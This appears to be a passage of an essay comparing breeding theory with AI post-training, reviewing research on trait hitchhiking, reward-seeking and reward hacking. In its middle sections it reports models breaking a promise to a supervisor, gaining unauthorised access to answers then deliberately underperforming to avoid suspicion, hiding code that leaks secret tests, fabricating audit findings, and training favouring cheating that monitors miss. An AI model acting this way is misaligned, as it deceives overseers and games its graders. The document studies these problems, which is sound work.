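*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls a trait a hitchhiker if training amplifies or suppresses it even though the reward doesn't explicitly target it. The same kind of correlated response reduced fertility in dairy cows.

Soubki and colleagues began with a toy model small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward, and some pairs also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers varied the association between the trait and quality, then trained the model for 2,000 updates. The trait became more common when the association was positive and less common when it was negative.

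The Price equation had to match these changes exactly, because the researchers could calculate every term. For a language model they would have to estimate the covariance from a sample of answers, so they also tested sampled estimates. The final estimate was off by at most half a percentage point with at least 64 samples per update, and by as much as 2.4 points with fewer.

#### Deference to wrong hints

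They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with four options and a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They used a simple version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average.

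To measure deference, Soubki and colleagues gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. They recorded how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint recommended that option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. They trained three models for each level of hint accuracy:

| Accuracy of hints in training | Models that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
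|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The Price equation estimates were close to the measured changes. Averaged over the three models, they differed by less than 0.016 at the end of training in every condition.

With four options, copying a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing. When hints are right at least 50% of the time, copying is a good strategy for a model that is still bad at arithmetic. But it is a poor one in the long run, because a model that always copied hints of 50% accuracy would get only half the questions right, while the models trained without hints learned to answer 99% correctly.

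GRPO may also make it hard for the model to stop copying. Each question has one hint, so if all eight sampled answers copy it, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The model would be stuck on a plateau because its answers no longer vary, like a PBT population whose members all use the same poor solution. Soubki and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Deference is not a pure case of hitchhiking, because copying a good hint also helps the model earn rewards, whereas the trait in the toy model had no effect on reward. Deference is closer to a shortcut that increased reward in training and did harm when the hints were wrong.

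#### Features inside the network

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, as it trained on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and followed 15 of these features. At the start, five correlated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five with neither.

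Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the unrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall. The changes levelled off after about three to five updates, although the model kept improving at mathematics. Estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

The transmission term could have complicated this result, because training can change how a network represents the same text. The researchers avoided this by measuring the features in a middle layer and training only the later layers. Developers would rarely want to restrict training this way, so tracking an internal trait in an ordinary run would be harder.

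#### From accounting to prediction

Both models are tiny by current standards. A more basic limit is that calculating ω requires the model from after the update as well as the one from before, so Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting for changes from one saved model to the next, not as forecasting.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) tries to forecast one trait, the length of a model's answers. It uses a relation similar to Δz = Gβ, the geneticist Russell Lande's version of the breeder's equation for several traits. G contains the genetic variances and covariances, as in index selection, and β is the strength of selection on each trait. The paper uses measurements of the model before reinforcement learning to explain why its answers usually get longer early in training, and why changing the prompt and the length limit can make them shorter instead. The forecast covers only the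 start of training, because the measurements become outdated as the population changes.

The selection term also includes chance. An update depends on which answers the model happened to produce, so a trait can gain probability by luck, as a gene variant can through drift. Only repeated runs can separate luck from the systematic effects of reward. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes what it calls a toy project, in which a small Qwen model chose its own rewards. Sixty runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the trained models gave themselves identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Because the rewards differed between runs, early chance differences could have changed the direction of later selection.

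Correlated changes can also be welcome. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness in realistic situations, including health and education. OpenAI reports improvements on dozens of behavioural tests, including in areas the training did not cover.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A trait such as reward-seeking may also spread because it helps the model earn rewards in many different settings. A reward-seeking model predicts what its grader will reward and does that, even when its users or developers want something else.

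*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

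A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model trains for 200 updates, and each one multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.05. A local trick works in only one environment, so it gains only from the updates there. Reward-seeking works everywhere and gains from all 200, but it starts out 1,000 times rarer than the local tricks:

| Environments | Updates in each | Growth of a local trick | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking at the end |
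|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 17,300× | 17,300× | 1,000 times rarer |
| 2 | 100 | 130× | 17,300× | 8 times rarer |
| 4 | 50 | 11× | 17,300× | 1.5 times as common |
| 10 | 20 | 2.7× | 17,300× | 6.5 times as common |

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model with a similar trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant.

The calculation assumes that reward-seeking earns as much as the local trick and that what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. It would also apply to other general strategies, such as reading the task carefully or trying to do what the user wants, which should benefit from a variety of environments too. Which strategy spreads fastest depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards something the developer didn't intend.

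Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that would score about as well as possible in training, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The essay also suggests that developers can help well-intentioned motivations score nearly as well, for instance through inoculation prompting, which reduces the conflict between the behaviour developers request and the behaviour they reward.

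### Models that side with their grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one then give the same answers. Neither the reward nor a penalty for bad behaviour can select for one over the other.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader and users preferred opposite coding styles. The style the grader rewarded in one copy's documents was the style users preferred in the other's. If the model's behavior is aimed mainly at satisfying the grader, each copy should write code in the style its own grader rewards.

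Changing only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because a helpful model might conclude that users like whatever the grader likes. The researchers saw models make this kind of inference in early tests. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. On coding style, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. These are the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

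| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore kept its promises mostly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly did not value it.

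When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the differences changed little over training. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than simply better at absorbing the documents. The results apply only to the tasks tested, mostly in coding, where training gives a model many clues about how it will be graded.

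Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After another group trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit flawed tests, its average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports a much smaller shift in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

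The rise during ordinary training may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The study was a project for a training course, so it may have missed a small change. Olmo's training may also have been too short, or its tasks too similar, for reward-seeking to spread. Comparing runs that differ only in the variety of their tasks would test whether task similarity explains the result.

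### Unintended solutions, from digital evolution to language models

Selection produced unintended solutions long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 paper by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects dozens of anecdotes from researchers. Simulated creatures selected for speed grew into tall towers and fell over, which counted as fast movement. A program meant to sort lists returned empty lists, which have nothing out of order.

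Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs found only in the test. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, organisms evolved that sped up at random, only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

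These programs came to behave differently under test conditions because variants that happened to do so survived, without any concept of a test. Language models can also reason about how someone will grade them, so they may find a loophole without many rounds of trial and error. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

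Like the evolved agents that raised their scores without doing the task, current models routinely write code that works only for the test cases or play down problems in their work, according to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. The evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard tools. In some attempts, the model hid code in its submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

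Even models trained to find bad behaviour can learn to cheat. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditing model first for how alarming its findings were, then for identifying behaviours they had planted in other models. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

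Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting points for an unwanted trait, which resembles index selection in livestock. But the penalty applies only to what a monitor detects. If the monitor catches nine out of ten cheating answers, training favours the kind it misses, and the monitor gradually becomes less useful.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor detects cheating, their method lets the model learn from it but confines the changes to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. Deleting these weights can also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, presumably because similar behaviours rely on the same weights. The overlap between traits helps the developer in this case, though so far this has been shown only in small models with simple monitors.

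## What breeding predicts for AI training, tested case by case

Breeding theory can only predict how AI training will behave where its terms have counterparts in AI. Some match closely, while others match loosely or not at all:

| Breeding term | Counterpart in AI | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Gene pool | The networks in PBT, the stored programs in evolutionary search, or the answers a model can already give in reinforcement learning | Close |
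| Mutation | Random changes to settings in PBT; rewriting by a language model in evolutionary search | Close for settings, loose for rewriting |
| Mating | Merging the weights of two models, or combining two programs | Loose; absent from ordinary PBT and reinforcement learning |
| Effective population size | The number of lineages that still contribute, or the number of samples a model learns from | Close for copied or retrained models, loose for sampled answers |
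| Heritability | The share of a measured advantage that a copy or descendant keeps on fresh tests | Close |
| Viability | Whether a program runs at all | Mostly absent, unless someone scores it |

### A test of the mapping

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) tests several of these matches with a simulation and trained models. In the simulation, a model's knowledge consists of 1,000 items, each with its own probability. A new model learns from n samples of its parent's output, so rare items can disappear by chance. Diversity, measured as the chance that two items drawn at random differ, falls by a fraction 1/n per generation. With 200 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 138 generations. A breeding population loses variation through drift in the same way, but at a rate of 1/(2Ne) because each animal carries two copies of every gene.

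Adding m real examples in each generation works like immigration. As long as they are a small minority of the samples, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation keeps two-thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, however many inherited samples there are. Keeping the rarest items takes far more real examples, since an item that occurs once in 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a fresh set of 10,000.

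Trained networks followed this pattern less exactly. In one experiment, each generation of an image network learned only from the previous generation's drawings of digits. Within 15 generations, the drawings fell from 30 kinds of digit to one. Adding about 10% real digits, roughly twice the share the simulation needed, kept all 30. Gilestro attributes the difference to the network's tendency to exaggerate its most common outputs.

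#### Merging as mating

Developers can combine models by averaging their weights. Gilestro trained three copies of a small language model, each on a different kind of task, and merged them. The merged model scored 65% overall, compared with 59% for the best specialist. With a larger model, the merged version scored 87% and the best specialist 81%. Merging can therefore combine advantages from separate lines, as crossing did for the nest-building mice.

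On harder tasks, the merged model only equalled the best specialist, at 41%. A system that sent each question to the right specialist scored 50%. Averaging models weakens a skill that only one parent has, whereas sexual reproduction passes genes on intact.

Repeated merging did much worse when it was mandatory. Three lineages each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. When every lineage had to merge with another in each generation, accuracy fell from 65% to 27%. Lineages reached about 80% if they never merged or if they merged only when the result beat the unmerged parent. Merging sped up early progress but did not raise the final level, since a single model that learned all six skills also reached 80%.

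Conflicting habits were the clearest source of damage. If one parent answers two-way questions with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2", the merged model will get some answers wrong by at least one parent's standards. Across 39 pairs of models, the share of questions on which the parents disagreed predicted the damage moderately well (rank correlation 0.45), but the distance between their weights did not. In the six-generation experiment, however, lineages collapsed in generation 4 even when the conflicting skills had not yet been introduced, so conflict does not explain the timing of the collapse.

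### Larger effective populations reach higher limits

Robertson's limit rises in proportion to effective population size, and flies bred from 1,600 parents gained about 1.6 times as much as flies bred from 160. In PBT, populations of 80 networks beat populations of 10 on Atari games. But doubling the population from 32 to 64 made the Humanoid results worse.

In reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent of population size is the number of answers the model samples for each question. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem. A group of 16 answers will contain a correct one 1.6% of the time, and a group of 512 will 40% of the time. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 answers per question. Further training with 16 answers made its mathematics scores worse, but with 512 answers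 it started improving again.

The proposed explanation resembles genetic drift. Rewarding one answer changes the probabilities of answers the model did not sample, which can make some correct ones rarer. In a simulation, small samples reduced the probability of some correct choices, while very large samples prevented such losses.

This prediction holds fairly well when a larger population finds or keeps rare solutions. It is less reliable in PBT, where a large population may have a small effective size because most of its members are copies of a few networks.

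### Very strong selection costs final gain

A breeder who keeps very few parents gains quickly but loses rare variants that could have helped later. Reinforcement learning can lose rare solutions in a similar way. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces these losses to problems that the original model solved only occasionally. Correct answers to these problems often don't appear in the sampled groups, so training doesn't reward them. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on these problems preserved the rare solutions.

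The robot experiments with PBT also support the prediction, but they mostly show the harm of selecting too often rather than of keeping too few networks. Gilestro found no harm when the best of the three language-model lineages replaced the worst after every generation. Among lineages that never merged, selection raised the average early, and final accuracy was 80.4% with selection and 79.6% without it. But this experiment could hardly have revealed any harm, because every lineage learned all six skills anyway.

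So far, the evidence in AI for this prediction is suggestive but indirect. A better test would vary the share of the population kept and hold everything else constant, as the bristle experiments did.

### A plateau often leaves usable variation

The bristle flies and the running mice stopped improving while they still had heritable variation. Crossing restarted the response in the nest-building mice, and fertiliser probably helped restart it in the high-protein maize. AI developers have also broken plateaus by changing the conditions. Liu and colleagues did so with larger samples, restarts improved PBT, and restating a mathematical problem let several search methods pass a limit they had shared.

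Some plateaus do reflect missing variation. *Select and Improve* describes small models that solved arithmetic problems with relabelled digits by working forward from the starting number or backward from the result. Each method suited one of the two types of problem. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning on harder problems, and no new method appeared. Models that had learned only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and those that had learned only the backward method at about 50%. Models that had learned both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning when to use each.

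A developer can bring in missing variation from outside. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then returned to reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training on a teacher's solutions is more like introducing new breeding stock than releasing variation that the population already had.

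The prediction is well supported, but a score can plateau whether or not useful variation remains. To find out whether any does, the developer has to change something and see whether progress resumes, as in breeding.

### Early trends extrapolate badly and replicates diverge

Most of the forecasts Leng checked for the Illinois maize were seriously wrong. Average progress in reinforcement learning has been easier to forecast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate as computation increases to estimate where performance will level off.

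Two choices make this easier than forecasting maize. The fit usually leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so it doesn't depend on the earliest trend. It also predicts success on the same kind of problems used in training, and averaging over 1,000 problems with 16 answers each keeps the noise low.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the accuracy of such forecasts depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. A forecast can also fail if the developer changes the method. For example, a curve fitted to the model that Liu and colleagues trained with 16 answers would have missed the later gains from using 512 answers.

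Individual populations can diverge widely. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, evolved tiny models that write a program to copy and mutate their own weights. Of 100 populations started from the same ancestor at the highest mutation rate, most died out as harmful mutations accumulated, and 12 stopped changing. At every mutation rate, the models that could still reproduce averaged only 57 to 60% on the task, up from the ancestor's 50%. The models trained with unreliable hints also diverged, and only some ended up following almost every wrong hint.

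Average progress in a large, well-measured reinforcement learning run is easier to forecast than breeding experience suggests. That experience is more useful as a warning against judging a method by one run.

### Unmeasured linked traits move

Selection for milk reduced fertility in dairy cows, and small models rewarded for correct answers learned to defer to wrong hints. Cheng and colleagues found side effects in larger models when they trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. Both improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tests one model improved while the other got worse.

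They suggest that training makes successful strategies more common, which improves performance on other tasks that need the same strategies and worsens it on tasks that need different ones. A strategy acts like a gene that affects two traits. The result also depends on which strategies the model tended to use before training, much as genetic correlations can differ between populations.

Traits unrelated to the score can change by chance instead. In another of Hintze's experiments, a replicating model carried 100 facts that did not affect selection. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of them, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

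This is one of the better-supported predictions, but developers can't tell from it which way a trait will move. They have to measure the trait in the particular model.

### Scores may rise through reliability before ability

The wind-tunnel flies' score rose far more than their flying speed, probably because more of them tried. A language model's score can also rise because the model more often gives correct answers it could already produce. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 measures how often the model succeeds in one attempt, and pass@k with a large k approximates the range of problems it can solve at all.

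Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but reduces the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely but did not add new ones, while training on a stronger model's answers could.

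#### Replies

One objection is that a model may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore scores the reasoning as well as the answer, and argues that training promotes correct reasoning. But Yue and colleagues had checked some answers by hand. Of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the original model solved, 24 had at least one answer with sound reasoning, so lucky guesses cannot explain much of the result on those problems.

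Other replies concern tasks with several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required a second search that depended on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five that the original missed and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, both solved 84. *KARL* (2026) reports clearer gains for agents that search for information. After training, the model solved some problems that it had not solved before.

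*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new abilities by making simple steps more reliable. A ten-step solution succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts if each step works half the time, but 35% of the time if each step works 90% of the time. The Illinois breeders likewise made existing variants more common until they had plants that would practically never have occurred in the original field.

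#### The position in 2026

More recent experiments have produced both results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But the paper also reports a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a much larger expansion in a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal program specifications. With 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the problems after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that it had previously failed, and failed one that it had previously solved.

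In Cheng and colleagues' own models, training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. The trained Qwen model generally used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model could never have used those strategies.

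Even a higher pass@k does not prove that a model has learned something new. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 1%, pass@256 rises from 23% to 92%, although the model could already solve the problem. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that to create an ability, training must not only make existing answers more likely but also involve something like search, interaction with an environment or new information.

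So the prediction is correct for much of the early improvement, particularly in mathematics. But reinforcement learning can sometimes extend what a model can solve in practice. The strongest evidence for this comes from tasks that the original model rarely solved or that require several dependent steps.

### Differences that weaken the analogy

AI populations can change in ways that animals cannot. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare three responses to a new environment. In Darwinian evolution, members keep their inherited behaviour, and the better-suited ones spread. In Lamarckian evolution, members also pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. In one example, recovering 99% of the growth initially lost takes about 145 generations with Darwinian evolution, 22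 with Lamarckian and 6 with agent-directed.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions that only one member in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour and that there is no mutation. By their formula, the rare type needs about 114 of the 145 Darwinian generations just to become common. Another assumption is that learning and search always move members in the right direction, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine a typical change broke almost as many tasks as it fixed.

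An informed model can still propose better changes than random mutation would. This should speed up early progress and reduce the need for large populations, but one model's proposals may be similar, so progress could stop sooner. In Lo and Zhao's example, generating ten variants instead of one only shortens adaptation from 6.2 generations to 3.9. Sharing results can make a large search more productive. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 of its agents, building on one another's findings, took around 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about fluid flow. The system then spent 17 hours formalising the solution and verifying it by computer.

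Inherited learning speeds up progress further. But it also makes frequent selection more dangerous than in a herd, because a network passes on all of an early lead, as happened in the PBT runs that cut their learning rates too soon.

Exact copying preserves gains that sexual reproduction might break up. A population of stored networks therefore loses nothing when selection stops, so relaxing selection reveals little about why the population reached a plateau. But exact copies add no variation. In the 12 populations that stopped changing in Hintze's experiment, a mutation had disabled the code that altered the weights. Models with this mutation spread because their offspring acquired no new harmful mutations. Without another source of change, exact copying makes an early plateau more likely.

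Storing ancestors reduces the expected harm from small populations and strong selection, since a developer can recover variants the current population has lost. In Gilestro's six-generation experiment, lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier scored 66%, compared with 27% for those that merged with a contemporary. But lineages that never merged scored about 80%. An archive helps only if it contains something the current population lacks.

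A developer can change the objective much faster than a breeder can change a herd, for example by adding harder problems mid-run. This should make plateaus easier to break and long-range forecasts less reliable. But a new objective can be wrong. When Lo and Zhao gave the agents in their model a mistaken target, generating more variants only made them reach the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection eventually corrected the population as a whole, because members with the right behaviour left more offspring.

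Bristle genes that killed flies limited their own spread, but in most AI training a flawed network is still copied if the flaw doesn't lower its score. Scores may therefore rise further than a breeder would expect, while unmeasured traits deteriorate more. Hintze selected self-replicating models only for how few resources they used to reproduce. In one generation, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.
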